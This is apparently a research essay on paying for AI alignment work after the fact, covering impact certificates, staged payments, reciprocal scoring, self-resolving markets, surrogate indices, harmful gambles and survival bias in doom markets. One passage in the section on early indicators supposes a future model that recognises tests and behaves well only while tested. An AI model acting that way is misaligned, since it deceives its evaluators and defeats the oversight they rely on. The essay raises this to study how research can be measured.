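Organisers can narrow that range by investing the stakes. If the winner receives a share of an index fund instead of a dollar, her money grows while she waits, in addition to her 17 per cent gain. She still can't use the money for anything else, and somebody has to hold it for ten years. If the organisation holding it has a 2 per cent chance each year of collapsing and losing everything, it has an 82 per cent chance of lasting the decade. A contract worth 70 cents then falls to 57, so she won't pay 60 for it. An independent trustee would reduce that risk, but the judges might still never meet.

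Interest helps an investor in research less, because the researcher has already spent the investor's $100,000 on salaries and computing. Only the retro funder's money can stay in a fund and earn interest. A funder that put the whole promised payment in trust on the first day would be much easier to believe, but it could not use that money for ten years.

### Selling to the next funder

An investor can sell her stake before the verdict, but then the buyer has to wait. *Chaining Retroactive Funders*, by Impact Markets, a start-up that was building such a market, proposes arranging these sales in advance, with each of several retro funders promising to buy from the one before. The start-up thinks investors and retro funders differ only in how much they care about profit, with no sharp line between them, so impatient people would hold a certificate first and patient people would hold it later.

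Its idealised timeline for a scientific paper suggests when the sales might happen. After one to three years, people can tell whether the researchers finished the paper and whether anyone read it. Most of its value is clear after ten years, and after 15 years experts hardly change their minds.

For example, suppose a paper costs $100,000 and has an even chance of looking promising after two years. Every two years after that, four in five of the remaining papers still look promising. About one in five papers still looks promising at year ten, when a final buyer pays $1 million for it. The first investor requires a return of 10 per cent a year, but the later funders are charities that accept 5 per cent.

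| Year | Seller | Buyer | Price if the paper still looks promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Investor | Funder A | $277,233 |
| 4 | Funder A | Funder B | $382,062 |
| 6 | Funder B | Funder C | $526,530 |
| 8 | Funder C | Funder D | $725,624 |
| 10 | Funder D | Final buyer | $1,000,000 |

Each price is 80 per cent of the next one, less two years' interest at 5 per cent. The investor has an even chance of receiving $277,233 after two years, which is worth about $115,000 to her today, so she pays for the paper. If she had to hold the certificate for all ten years, it would be worth about $79,000 and she would decline.

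The whole gain comes from the later funders accepting a lower return than the investor. If they also required 10 per cent, the investor's stake would again be worth $79,000, because discounting at that rate over five two-year waits reduces its value as much as discounting over one ten-year wait.

Two of Impact Markets' figures are too optimistic. In one example, a fifth of the projects fail after a retro funder has bought their certificates, and the next funder pays 120 per cent of the earlier price for the rest. A funder who bought five certificates at $100 each would then sell four for $480 and lose $20. To break even, she would need $125 for each, before any interest. The start-up also estimates that an investor who picks winners twice as often as a funder could wait eight or nine years to be paid, even if she could earn 30 per cent a year elsewhere. But in that example she gets back $20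 for every $10 she spends, and at 30 per cent a year her money would double elsewhere in a little over two and a half years.

Every price in the chain also depends on how likely people think the final buyer is to pay. If they put the chance at 70 per cent, every price in the table falls by 30 per cent. The investor's stake is then worth about $80,000, which is too little for her to back the paper, even though she planned to sell eight years before the final buyer had to pay. In this example, she stops backing the paper once the chance falls below 87 per cent.

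Impact Markets suggests recruiting final buyers among start-ups that will be rich only if they succeed. For example, a start-up developing cultured meat could promise part of its IPO proceeds to whoever had funded the research it needed. For impact in general, Austin Chen of Manifund writes that the final buyer will probably be God or an aligned superintelligence, neither of which can commit to paying today.

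If there is a credible buyer at the end of the chain, every funder has to forecast the final verdict, even a funder who sells long before then. Without such a buyer, a funder can still profit by guessing what the next funder will pay, so a certificate could be resold for years at prices unrelated to the research.

### Paying in stages

A funder who doesn't want to rely on a chain could pay part of the reward at earlier checkpoints. Impact Markets describes this as choosing how much certainty to buy. A funder who pays when a paper appears, or after its initial reception, takes more risk but can pay less.

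Suppose the funder in the original example divides its expected $200,000 among three payments.

| Checkpoint | Chance of passing | Payment | Expected payment | Value today at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another team replicates the result, year 1 | 50% | $80,000 | $40,000 | $36,364 |
| The method works on new models, year 3 | 30% | $200,000 | $60,000 | $45,079 |
| Judges give a favourable verdict, year 10 | 20% | $500,000 | $100,000 | $38,554 |
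| Total | | | $200,000 | $119,997 |

The investor now has a reason to pay the $100,000, and the funder expects to spend no more than before. But some of the money goes to work that the judges will reject. If every project that passes a later checkpoint has passed the earlier ones, one project in ten will collect $280,000 and then fail the final verdict, and one in five will collect only $80,000. Together these projects receive 22 per cent of the funder's money.

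Early payments also change what researchers try to do. Suppose a researcher can tune her method to the first two tests, which raises her chances of passing them to 60 and 40 per cent but lowers her chance of a favourable verdict in year ten from 20 to 15 per cent. Under a single payment of $1 million, this would cost her and her investor $50,000 in expected money. Under the staged scheme they gain $3,000, or about $12,700 in today's value because the extra money arrives early. Only the last payment rewards lasting value. If a funder makes it too small, researchers will design their work for the early tests, but if the funder makes it larger, they and their investors will again have to wait for more of their money.

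### Forecasting the other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters without needing a final verdict. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with strong records into two groups that cannot communicate. Everyone answers the same question, and the organisers pay each forecaster according to the squared distance between her answer and the other group's median, with more for closer answers. They can therefore pay within weeks for a forecast about the next century.

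The reason to expect honest work is that the truth is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the groups expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to give. They could also agree on a less accurate answer, though. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all make the same prediction of how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and any of these would win. But if everybody knows that one of them always does the serious modelling, the other two must do it as well, provided they trust it to lead them to the same number.

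The model behind the method also assumes that forecasters start without any opinion. Each person's own evidence is then her best guide to both the truth and what the others will say. In most fields, people start with a shared opinion, which changes the result.

Suppose the accepted view is that a method's long-run value is 0 on some scale, and a forecaster runs a test that suggests 12. She trusts the two equally, so her honest estimate is 6, and she expects the other forecasters' tests to average 6 too. If all the forecasters care equally about being right and winning the prize, each will report a third of her own test result. This forecaster expects the others to report 2 on average, so she reports 4, halfway between that and her honest estimate. If they all cared only about the prize, everyone would report 0, and the reports would not reflect the test results.

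Karger and colleagues address the problem of private knowledge with large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 per cent. The finder must still persuade enough teammates to move the median. That may be easy if the evidence is an article, but hard if it is a specialist's suspicion that a popular safety method has a flaw.

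Reciprocal scoring was tested in June 2021 on 1,284 members of the public, who answered ten questions on topics such as Covid, the weather and share prices. The answers would be known on 30 June, less than four weeks later. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of 17 expert forecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third could win prizes by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group.

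This shows that people will work as hard to match experts as to match real outcomes. But the organisers had promised the expert panel prizes for its accuracy on the real outcomes, so the result doesn't show that those outcomes are unnecessary.

A second study removed that support. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 Covid policies or bundles of policies would save. Nobody could ever check most of these estimates. The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Despite this agreement, the forecasters underestimated total Covid deaths, the one figure that people could check. Their median estimate for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end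 of September.

Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by 15 per cent on average. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using reciprocal scoring for forecasts about long-range dangers and ways of reducing them. Those forecasts would be tied to the truth only by each forecaster's confidence that the others were trying to find it.

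### Settling on a late trader's forecast

A market could let later traders learn from earlier ones, which separate groups cannot do. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that works without the real outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last forecast stands in for the outcome. The sponsor pays earlier traders for moving the forecast closer to the last one, and pays the last few traders a flat fee.

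Let r be the last forecast of the chance of success, q a trader's own forecast and p the forecast just before hers. With b setting the size of the stakes, as in Hanson's formula, she receives

b × [r × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))]

The sponsor can get the same result from an ordinary automated market maker by paying r for each contract on success and 1 − r for each contract on failure. The trader who earlier spent $511 on 847 contracts, moving the price from 50 to 70 cents, would make $167 if the last forecast were 80 per cent and lose $87 if it were 50 per cent.

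The flat fee is needed because a trader can influence the people just after her. If they believe her, she may gain by exaggerating, since the formula pays more for confident agreement than for hesitant agreement. Her influence shrinks as more people with their own information join the market. The sponsor therefore scores a trader only if at least k others come after her, and pays the rest the flat fee.

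The proof needs five assumptions. Traders are rational and indifferent to risk, they start from the same beliefs, and everyone knows both facts. Each has some private information, which others can work out from her forecast. Given the truth, knowing one trader's information doesn't help predict another's. Nobody's information is almost worthless or almost conclusive. If all this holds and k is large enough, Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, so no trader can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. Traders could also settle into repeating one number, but they would then earn nothing.

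Their formula shows how large k might have to be. If each trader has one clue that points the right way 70 per cent of the time, then with 45 later traders, nobody can expect a lie to shift the last forecast by more than one percentage point. If the clues are right only 55 per cent of the time, 461 later traders are needed. Some alignment topics don't have 45 specialists, and specialists on the same topic often read the same papers and talk to each other. Copies of one language model would be cheap to use as traders, but their clues would not be independent.

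This design does work for the forecaster whose test suggested 12, because later traders can see her forecast and infer what she found, but only if they believe her. If they dismiss her forecast, the price drifts back to the accepted view and she loses money, with no verdict in 2036 to pay her back.

Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that a market settled on its own prices is a bubble with no underlying value. It mentions a replication market that predicted 75 per cent of results correctly and paid out on its final prices because the replications took much longer than planned. But the traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so their success is weak evidence of how they would have traded if they had expected to be paid on the final prices.

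A sponsor could partly tie traders' payouts to the judges' verdict by auditing some markets at random. Suppose a specialist believes a method has a 70 per cent chance of working but expects the market to end at 40 per cent. If every market pays out according to its last forecast, her most profitable forecast is 40 per cent. If the sponsor will draw one market in ten after trading and settle it on the judges' later verdict instead, her most profitable forecast rises only to 43 per cent. If the audited markets also pay ten times as much, it rises to about 56 per cent. Most traders would still get their money quickly, but somebody would have to fund and protect the large payments for ten years.

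### Early indicators

Economists often need to know a policy's long-run effect before the long run arrives. They use surrogates, which are early measurements that stand in for the later outcome, as doctors use the size of a tumour to stand in for survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several of them into one prediction. They take the policy's effect on each indicator from a new experiment, and use older records of other people to learn how the indicators relate to the final outcome. In the simplest case,

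long-run effect = w₁ × (effect on indicator 1) + w₂ × (effect on indicator 2) + …

where the older records supply the weights w.

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme for Californians on welfare in the 1980s. Its evaluators had chosen participants at random and tracked their employment for nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that period. The researchers tried to estimate this result from only the first 18 months of Riverside data. The average effect over those months was 11.7 points, nearly twice the nine-year effect, because the benefit faded. They then used records from three other places to learn how early work, earnings and welfare payments predicted average employment over nine years. This gave an estimate of 6.1 points, but only 1.1 points when they used just the first three months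 of data.

The method, called the surrogate index, requires three assumptions: people in the new experiment were assigned to treatment at random, or as good as at random; the treatment affects the final outcome only through the indicators; and the indicators predict the outcome in the new setting as they did in the old one. In California, the researchers could check the answer because nine years of outcomes were already available for the other three places. In other trials, Bernard, Lee and Wang found that the surrogate index gave estimates that were too low on average.

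Internet companies have the most practice at shortening the wait, because they run thousands of short experiments and care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that an effect rarely changes direction over time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) studied 200 experiments at Netflix and found that a decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 per cent of cases. It concludes that the chance to run more experiments outweighs the occasional mistake.

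The exceptions are worrying for anyone who wants to reward safety. Facebook once switched off some of its protections against low-quality posts for a random group of users. Removing the filters for clickbait and pages full of advertisements had the largest effect. After a month these users were more active on most measures, but after two years they were less active. A team that judged the change by the first month would have chosen the wrong policy. *Evaluating for the Long Term* also describes "metric gaming". If users who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60, a team can send everyone a notification on the seventh day. This raises seven-day activity but removes the reason it used to predict 60-day activity.

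*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) illustrates a milder failure. A surrogate index estimated an intervention's effect on 18-month revenue about as well as the actual 18-month figures did. But choosing whom to target using only revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the existing policy.

### One alignment paper

If a 2026 paper presents a method for stopping models from deceiving their users, a funder who wants to reward it by 2029 has three obvious indicators to use.

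| Indicator | Likely wait | What it can show | How a researcher could aim at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication by another team | Months | The result was not a mistake or an accident | Make a narrow claim about small open models |
| Use by AI developers | One to three years | The method is practical | Make it cheap, and make sure it improves scores that developers publish |
| Results on the next generation of models | One or two years | The gains survive one step up in capability | Concentrate on failures that the next models are sure to share |

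The last indicator, success on the next models, probably deserves the most weight because it is an early version of success on later ones. Sigerson and colleagues report that an early version of the outcome itself is often hard to improve on. Replication and use by developers are less direct measures of what the funder wants. Skilled teams may produce work that is both easy to replicate and useful for a long time, so the two would be correlated in old records even if making a paper easier to replicate did not make its method last. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a hidden common cause of this kind leads to overestimates and can even make a harmful change look beneficial.

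Paying for the indicators would weaken them further. Suppose 20 out of 100 papers pass all three tests. After ten years, eight of those 20 prove valuable, as do four of the other 80, so a paper that passes has a 40 per cent chance of lasting value. Now suppose a funder starts to pay for passing, and researchers learn to get 30 of the other 80 papers to pass without improving their methods. Then 50 papers pass, about 9.5 of them will prove valuable, and the chance falls to 19 per cent. A funder who still relies on the 40 per cent figure pays about twice what the papers are worth, and will not find out until the ten years are up.

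The requirement that old patterns still hold is harder to meet in alignment research than in job training. A record of how methods fared from the models of 2023 to those of 2026 would cover systems whose behaviour people could mostly check. If a later model can recognise a test and behave well only during the test, good early results could stop predicting how a method will do later, or could favour methods that teach models to hide their behaviour. More data on the older models would not reveal this change.

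A funder can make the indicators harder to game by having independent testers design new attacks after a paper appears, so that its authors cannot prepare for them. It can also hold back part of the reward for a random sample of papers until the ten-year verdict. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating an early indicator requires at least some long experiments, and in alignment the sampled papers would serve as those experiments. A funder that began in 2026 could not check its indicators against a ten-year verdict until 2036, and until then its payments would rest on an untested guess about which early results matter.

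## Does paying only for success reward harmful gambles?

A retro funder pays nothing for bad results, so an investor loses the same amount whether her project achieves nothing or does great harm. She may therefore profit from work that everyone expected to do more harm than good. In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022), Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author who writes as Ofer tentatively conclude that it would be a mistake to open an impact market until someone finds a reliable way to prevent this.

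### A price that stops at zero

Suppose a project costs $100,000 and has a 40 per cent chance of doing $1 million of good and a 60 per cent chance of doing $2 million of harm. Its expected value is a loss of $800,000, even before its cost, so a sensible grant-maker would refuse it. But if a retro funder will pay the full value of a good result, a certificate for the project is worth up to $400,000 to an investor. If the project does harm, she loses only what she invested. Even if she requires a return of 10 per cent a year, she could wait more than 14 years for the payment and still expect to come out ahead.

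Let V be the value of the result, which is negative if the project does harm, and let E stand for the average over possible outcomes. The project's value to the world is E[V], while the certificate is worth E[max(V, 0)]. The difference is the expected harm, which is $1.2 million here. If the bad outcome did $200 million of harm instead of $2 million, the certificate would still be worth $400,000.

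An ordinary grant can go to a harmful project only if at least one funder misjudges it. In an impact market, every investor could agree that the project is a bad idea and still pay up to $400,000 for the certificate, because that is an accurate forecast of what the retro funder will pay. Short sellers would not correct the price either. Someone who sold borrowed certificates at a valuation of $300,000 would lose $100,000 on average.

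Alexander gives a larger example in *Impact Markets*. A $1 million malaria project would be worth $5 million if it works, but it has a 25 per cent chance of giving everyone cancer, which would do $100 million of harm. He puts the expected loss at $20 million, yet investors would expect to receive $3.75 million.

Denis Drescher, of the start-up Impact Markets, calls this problem "distribution mismatch". The mismatch also gives teams a reason to make safe projects riskier. If a method is certain to be worth $300,000, its owners could gain $100,000 by replacing it with the gamble above. Owners of a failing project have even more reason to gamble, because their certificates will soon be worthless anyway.

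### Why is alignment research exposed?

Alignment research can do active harm, whereas a failed charity project usually just wastes money. A method that makes a model easier to steer also makes it more useful, which may lead developers to build more powerful models sooner. Cotton-Barratt and Ofer also mention dangerous machine-learning experiments, the spread of hazardous information and fiercer competition between AI companies. Ofer imagines a researcher publishing an idea that could greatly speed up AI development. The researcher can't easily make money from an idea she gives away, but a retro funder might reward her for it.

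Funders disagree about whether even very large projects have done good or harm. Ofer's example is OpenAI, whose founding many people in effective altruism consider harmful, though Ofer takes no side. Even if everyone had thought so at the time, OpenAI might still have turned out to be extremely beneficial. Its certificates would have been worth about $100 million if investors had seen a 10 per cent chance that some later funder would pay $1 billion for them.

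How much this matters depends on how common such projects are. Ofer thinks that most work with a substantial chance of preventing an existential catastrophe also has a substantial chance of causing one. Drescher finds that view unusual and can generally think of only a few ways a given article about these dangers could do harm.

### Which projects would a market add?

Even if Drescher is right about the typical project, the projects a market adds might not be typical. Ordinary funders already support the work they like, so a market would mostly add projects they declined or never heard of. Ofer expects these to be harmful more often than average. They are also the projects for which paying full value makes the most sense, because an investor may know something the funder missed.

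Suppose funders have declined 100 projects that cost $100,000 each. Ninety are harmless but unpromising, with a 5 per cent chance of producing $1 million of good. Five are overlooked gems, with a 50 per cent chance of producing $1 million of good and no risk of harm. The other five are harmful gambles like the one above. Investors reject the 90 unpromising projects because their certificates are worth only $50,000 each. They fund the gems, whose certificates are worth $500,000 each, and the gambles, whose certificates are worth $400,000 each.

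Harmful gambles were only one in 20 of the declined projects, but they are half of the projects that investors fund. The gems add $2.5 million of expected good, and the gambles add $4 million of expected harm. At these values, a market would need more than eight gems for every five gambles to do more good than harm, even before costs.

One reader hoped that ordinary funders would join the market too, so that it would not consist of projects they had rejected. Ofer replied that any project that could get money only because the market existed would still be more suspect than most. That seems right, but nobody has measured how many of these projects are valuable and how many are harmful gambles.

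### The comparison with start-ups

Shareholders in an ordinary company also keep the gains, but limited liability means they can lose no more than they invested. One reader asked why charity should meet a stricter standard than business, especially since the final buyers of certificates at least want to do good. Another pointed out that business owners originally had full liability, and that the usual defence of limiting it is that too few people would otherwise back new ventures.

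However, a company still pays for the harm it does until its money runs out. If a company with $1.5 million in assets does $2 million of harm, the victims can sue, and the shareholders may lose the whole $1.5 million. The owner of an impact certificate can't be charged for harm. Cotton-Barratt adds that start-ups usually do things they can expand if they work and stop if they don't. He is more worried about work whose effects last even if nobody continues it. For example, a researcher can't take back a dangerous method after publishing it, whereas a charity can stop distributing a bad medicine.

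Denis, Dony and Matt, the Impact Markets team, compared their market to a prize contest and noted that long-running prizes do not routinely cause catastrophes. This is some reassurance about prizes in general, but Ofer knew of no large retroactive scheme for work on existential risks, so there was no known track record in the field where failures could do the most harm.

### Vetting what people can sell

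A market can refuse to list dangerous projects. Denis and colleagues ran their market on their own server, where they could hide or delete any certificate. They also offered Ofer and Cotton-Barratt places on a vetting committee. Drescher preferred to sell certificates for specific texts, such as papers, and thought outreach campaigns were a bad fit. Alexander suggests that spotting possible harm may be easier than predicting success, which would make a vetter's job easier than a grant committee's.

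Vetting can still do more good than harm despite some mistakes, if the possible harm is limited. Suppose vetters catch four of the five gambles in the example and wrongly reject one of the five gems. Investors then fund four gems and one gamble, and the expected result is $1.2 million of good instead of $1.5 million of harm. But if the gamble they miss could do $200 million of harm, the expected loss is about $118 million.

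Some harms are also hard to judge. One of the organisers picked an essay on the future of nuclear war as the riskiest submission to their market, because it might give ideas to people who wanted to start one, but thought it might also be the most valuable.

Vetting can fail on a large scale even when the question is simpler. Patnaik (2026) cites a study suggesting that fewer than 16 per cent of the carbon credits issued to the projects it investigated represented real effects on emissions. The problem there was exaggerated benefits, not hidden harm. But if vetters cannot reliably confirm a benefit that a seller claims, they will probably find it even harder to rule out a harm that hasn't happened yet.

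Vetters also need to be independent of the market's success. Cotton-Barratt and Ofer point out that the founders of an impact market could sell certificates for having founded it. They could become rich if the market did great good but would lose little if it did great harm, so they would face the same temptation as their customers. The two therefore want donors to support this work only through ordinary grants.

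### Making investors pay for harm

A reader, harsimony, suggested that everyone who wants a retroactive reward should first put down a deposit, which the retro funder could destroy if the project did more harm than good. In the original example, a deposit of just over $500,000 would make the gamble unprofitable. A deposit of only a quarter of the possible harm is enough because the investor also has to recover her $100,000 from a project that usually fails.

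But deposits are expensive over a long wait. If the money earns 5 per cent a year and the investor requires 10 per cent, tying up $500,000 for ten years costs her about $482,000 by the end. Suppose a harmless project costs $100,000 and has an even chance of earning $1 million. To justify investing, she needs an expected payout of $259,374 for the research plus about $482,000 for the deposit, but the expected payout is only $500,000. Safer projects could require smaller deposits, but somebody would have to estimate the danger of each one in advance.

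Other readers proposed leaving that estimate to insurers. Anyone selling a certificate would have to buy insurance against all the harm her project might do, and a trusted board would later assess that harm. A fair premium for the harmful gamble would be $1.2 million, three times what the certificate is worth, so nobody would fund the project. The premium for a harmless project would be very small. Researchers would have to buy the insurance before they started, because the danger would have passed by the time they sold a successful project's certificate.

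Insurance covers harm only up to the amount the insurer can pay. Suppose a project has a one in 1,000 chance of doing $50 billion of harm, so its expected harm is $50 million. An insurer with $100 million would go bankrupt in the bad case but could lose no more than that, so a premium of $100,000 would cover its expected loss. Like the investor, it would ignore most of the harm. The worst disasters might also leave nobody to assess the claim.

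*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) considers letting citizens make negative contributions to projects that hurt them, in a scheme where contributions determine how much money a project gets. This would count harms that funding otherwise ignores, but it would also let people take money away from projects they merely disliked, including speech. In a retroactive scheme, negative contributions would also come too late to stop a gamble that paid off, and nobody would have a reason to make them because nobody had been hurt.

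### Judging the gamble as well as the result

Under Drescher's main remedy, attributed impact, the retro funder pays for either the value that people could reasonably have expected beforehand or the value that the project turned out to have, whichever is lower. The harmful gamble had a negative expected value, so its certificate earns nothing even if the project succeeds. Denis and colleagues summarise the condition as a requirement that people see the work as "morally good, positive-sum, and non-risky before the action takes place".

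The exact rule makes a large difference. The table compares the harmful gamble with two other projects that cost $100,000. A careful project has a 20 per cent chance of doing $1 million of good and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is $200,000. A mixed project has an even chance of doing $1 million of good or $700,000 of harm, so its expected value is $150,000. For each project, the table gives the certificate's value to an investor at the start, ignoring the wait.

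| What the retro funder pays for a success | Careful project | Mixed project | Harmful gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its full value | $200,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| The lower of its expected value and its actual value | $40,000 | $75,000 | $0 |
| Its full value, but only if its expected value exceeded its cost | $200,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Its expected value divided by its chance of success, if positive | $200,000 | $150,000 | $0 |

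If a funder pays the lower figure, she stops the harmful gamble but also the careful project. A success would earn at most $200,000, and the investor would have only a one in five chance of getting it. If she instead uses the expected value only as a test, the careful project can go ahead, but investors will prefer the mixed one, which is worth less to the world.

Under the last rule, an investor can expect to receive exactly what the project is worth. The funder would pay $300,000 for the mixed project's $1 million success and hold back the rest because the project could have done harm. But she would have to estimate both the chance of success and the possible harm, and retroactive funding was supposed to spare her much of that work. Alexander accepts that having to consider earlier risks weakens the case for impact markets, though he thinks the funder's job would still be easier than predicting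 success.

She would also make these estimates after the project had succeeded, when outcome bias is likely to make the original decision look better. The harmful gamble would pass the test in the third row only if its chance of success had been above 70 per cent. A judge who thinks in hindsight that the chance was 75 per cent, not 40, will put its expected value at $250,000 and pay the full $1 million. She would also pay if she got the chance right but thought failure would have done only $400,000 of harm, which is an easy mistake when the harm never happened. If investors expect judges to approve a successful gamble of this kind one time in four, its certificate is worth $100,000, enough to cover its cost if the wait is short.

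One reader who had defended impact markets came to think that they lacked a public plan for each project, posted before the work began. A later funder could cite the plan to argue that nobody should have backed the project. Independent forecasters could post their estimates of the chance and size of any harm at the same time. The certificate's price could not replace these forecasts, because it leaves out the harm.

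The plan would have to be specific. Cotton-Barratt and Ofer warn that a team could launch a safe project and later add a dangerous one. Denis and colleagues answer that a certificate covers only the work it describes, so the addition would earn nothing. This is a good answer for a single paper. But Ofer points out that a certificate for founding an organisation might not list its activities, so its owners could claim credit for almost anything the organisation did later.

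### The most careless buyer

Even perfect judgement by retro funders will not discourage investors unless they expect it. Suppose a retro funder has probability s of correctly refusing to reward the harmful gamble, and otherwise pays $1 million for a success. If only one funder can buy the certificate, it is worth (1 − s) × $400,000. If the owner can approach n funders who decide independently, it is worth (1 − sⁿ) × $400,000, because the owner needs only one of them to agree.

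| Chance that each funder refuses | Certificate's value with one possible buyer | Value with ten possible buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 | $399,609 |
| 75% | $100,000 | $377,475 |
| 90% | $40,000 | $260,529 |
| 99% | $4,000 | $38,247 |

With one possible funder and no wait for payment, the project is unprofitable if the chance of refusal is above 75 per cent. With ten possible funders, each would have to refuse more than 97 per cent of the time. A ten-year wait makes the gamble less attractive, but an investor who requires a return of 10 per cent a year would still just break even if each of the ten funders refused 90 per cent of the time.

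These prices apply when nobody knows which funders are careless. If investors can identify one careless funder with enough money, the certificate is worth the full $400,000, even if the other nine always refuse. As Cotton-Barratt and Ofer point out, careful funders therefore do little to lower the price. However, a careless funder can buy only as many certificates as its budget allows.

Funders could announce in advance which gambles they will refuse to reward. One reader suggested that someone could have posted an early warning about OpenAI, asking retro funders not to reward it even if it happened to turn out well. Such a warning would help if most of the likely funders agreed with it. But Ofer expects people to avoid criticising their colleagues in public, and warning about a dangerous experiment can draw attention to the experiment.

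Some funders may have no such policy. Briman and colleagues describe Optimism's programme as rewarding verified impact instead of projected outcomes. That is a reasonable way to reward useful software, which seldom risks catastrophe, but an alignment fund that copied it would be one of the careless buyers.

Denis and colleagues reply that anyone with money and a large Twitter following can already promise rewards for risky work, and that few investors will risk much money when a buyer may never appear. This reply is persuasive while retroactive funding is scarce, but Ofer asks what would happen if retro funders were spending billions of dollars a few years from now. Investors could then reasonably expect at least one funder to buy a risky project that had turned out well. A larger market would make payment more likely for people who had gambled as well as for good researchers.

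A funder of alignment research could limit the danger by running a closed scheme. It would vet and register each plan at the start, and investors could sell their certificates only to the funder. Another donor could still reward the same work separately, but investors would have less reason to count on that. But investors could no longer sell to a chain of patient funders, so they would have to wait for the final verdict or rely on the funder to pay in stages.

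## Will there be a judge after advanced AI, and will it pay?

An alignment method may not face its decisive test until someone builds an AI system capable of defeating it. If the method then fails badly enough, nobody will be left to judge the research, pay for it or be paid. A promise to reward alignment research later therefore has value only in futures that go at least tolerably well, which changes both the prices traders will set and the risks researchers will want to take.

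### How survival distorts a price

Suppose every developer relies on a method that has a 30 per cent chance of working on highly capable systems. One contract pays $1 if judges later find that the method worked, another pays $1 if they find that it failed, and neither pays if no judges survive. Traders who plan to keep their money until the verdict can ignore outcomes in which no judges survive, because their money would then be worthless however they bet. The first contract's price therefore reflects the chance that the method works, given that someone survives to judge it.

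Let w be the chance that the method works, a the chance that judges survive if it does, and f the chance that they survive if it doesn't. The price of the first contract is

price = (w × a) ÷ (w × a + (1 − w) × f)

In the table, w is always 30 per cent and a is 90 per cent.

| Chance that judges survive if the method fails | Price of a contract on success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 30 cents |
| 50% | 44 cents |
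| 20% | 66 cents |
| 0% | $1.00 |

The price rises as failure becomes more dangerous, even though the method is no better. In the bottom row, nobody can win a bet against the method. Low prices were the most reliable forecasts in the early replication markets, but in a market like this one, methods whose failure would kill everyone would have the highest prices. A funder could work back from the price of 66 cents to 30 per cent if she knew a and f, but people disagree about those chances at least as much as they disagree about the method.

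Cancelling bets if humanity dies does not help, because nobody could use the refund. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* has such a rule, which cancels all trades if the world is "unambiguously dead". Traders can instead bet on something observable beforehand. *AI Doom Markets* links to a market on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, will claim to be more than 50 per cent sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. That market can resolve while people are still alive, but only on the basis of his stated opinion.

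The danger also affects investors who would otherwise have spent their money sooner. Those who would have saved it anyway lose nothing extra by putting it into research. If there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of avoiding one for ten years is about 60 per cent. In the earlier example of a $100,000 project with a one in five chance of success, an investor who required a 10 per cent return needed a promise of about $1.3 million to wait ten years. With this added risk, she would need about $2.2 million. Donors who worry most about AI would ask for the most, because they think money can do unusual good before advanced AI arrives.

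### Yudkowsky's market

Yudkowsky opened a play-money market on Manifold, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, in which traders bet on what the reason for an okay outcome will be. It is set to close in 2200. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. An outcome is "okay" if it achieves at least 20 per cent of the value an ideal one could have achieved and the people now living don't die or suffer some other awful fate.

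Traders can choose from more than a dozen explanations. When the market had 593 traders, the most favoured explanation, at 19 per cent, was that some fairly simple approach works, such as training a model on human writing and then teaching it to be kind. Another, at 18 per cent, was that AI advances gradually enough for researchers to keep experimenting safely and to apply each discovery to the next problem in time. Deferred evaluation depends on something like this second explanation, because later judges can learn from a series of models only if no single failure ends the series.

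These prices, like Hanson's bets on a future consensus, are conditional, so they don't show how likely a good future is. Yudkowsky also warns that listing many separate stories makes a good outcome sound more likely than it is.

The prices are a weak guide even to the shares. The gradual route stood at 8 per cent when the Manifold market had 559 traders, and at more than twice that when it had 593. One trader expected the market to predict worse than usual "as you can't collect if you're dead". Another urged a fellow trader to sell and put the money into questions that would settle sooner, but the fellow trader declined because he was betting mainly to inform people with influence over research. Motives like that make the market more like an opinion poll weighted by how much each person spends.

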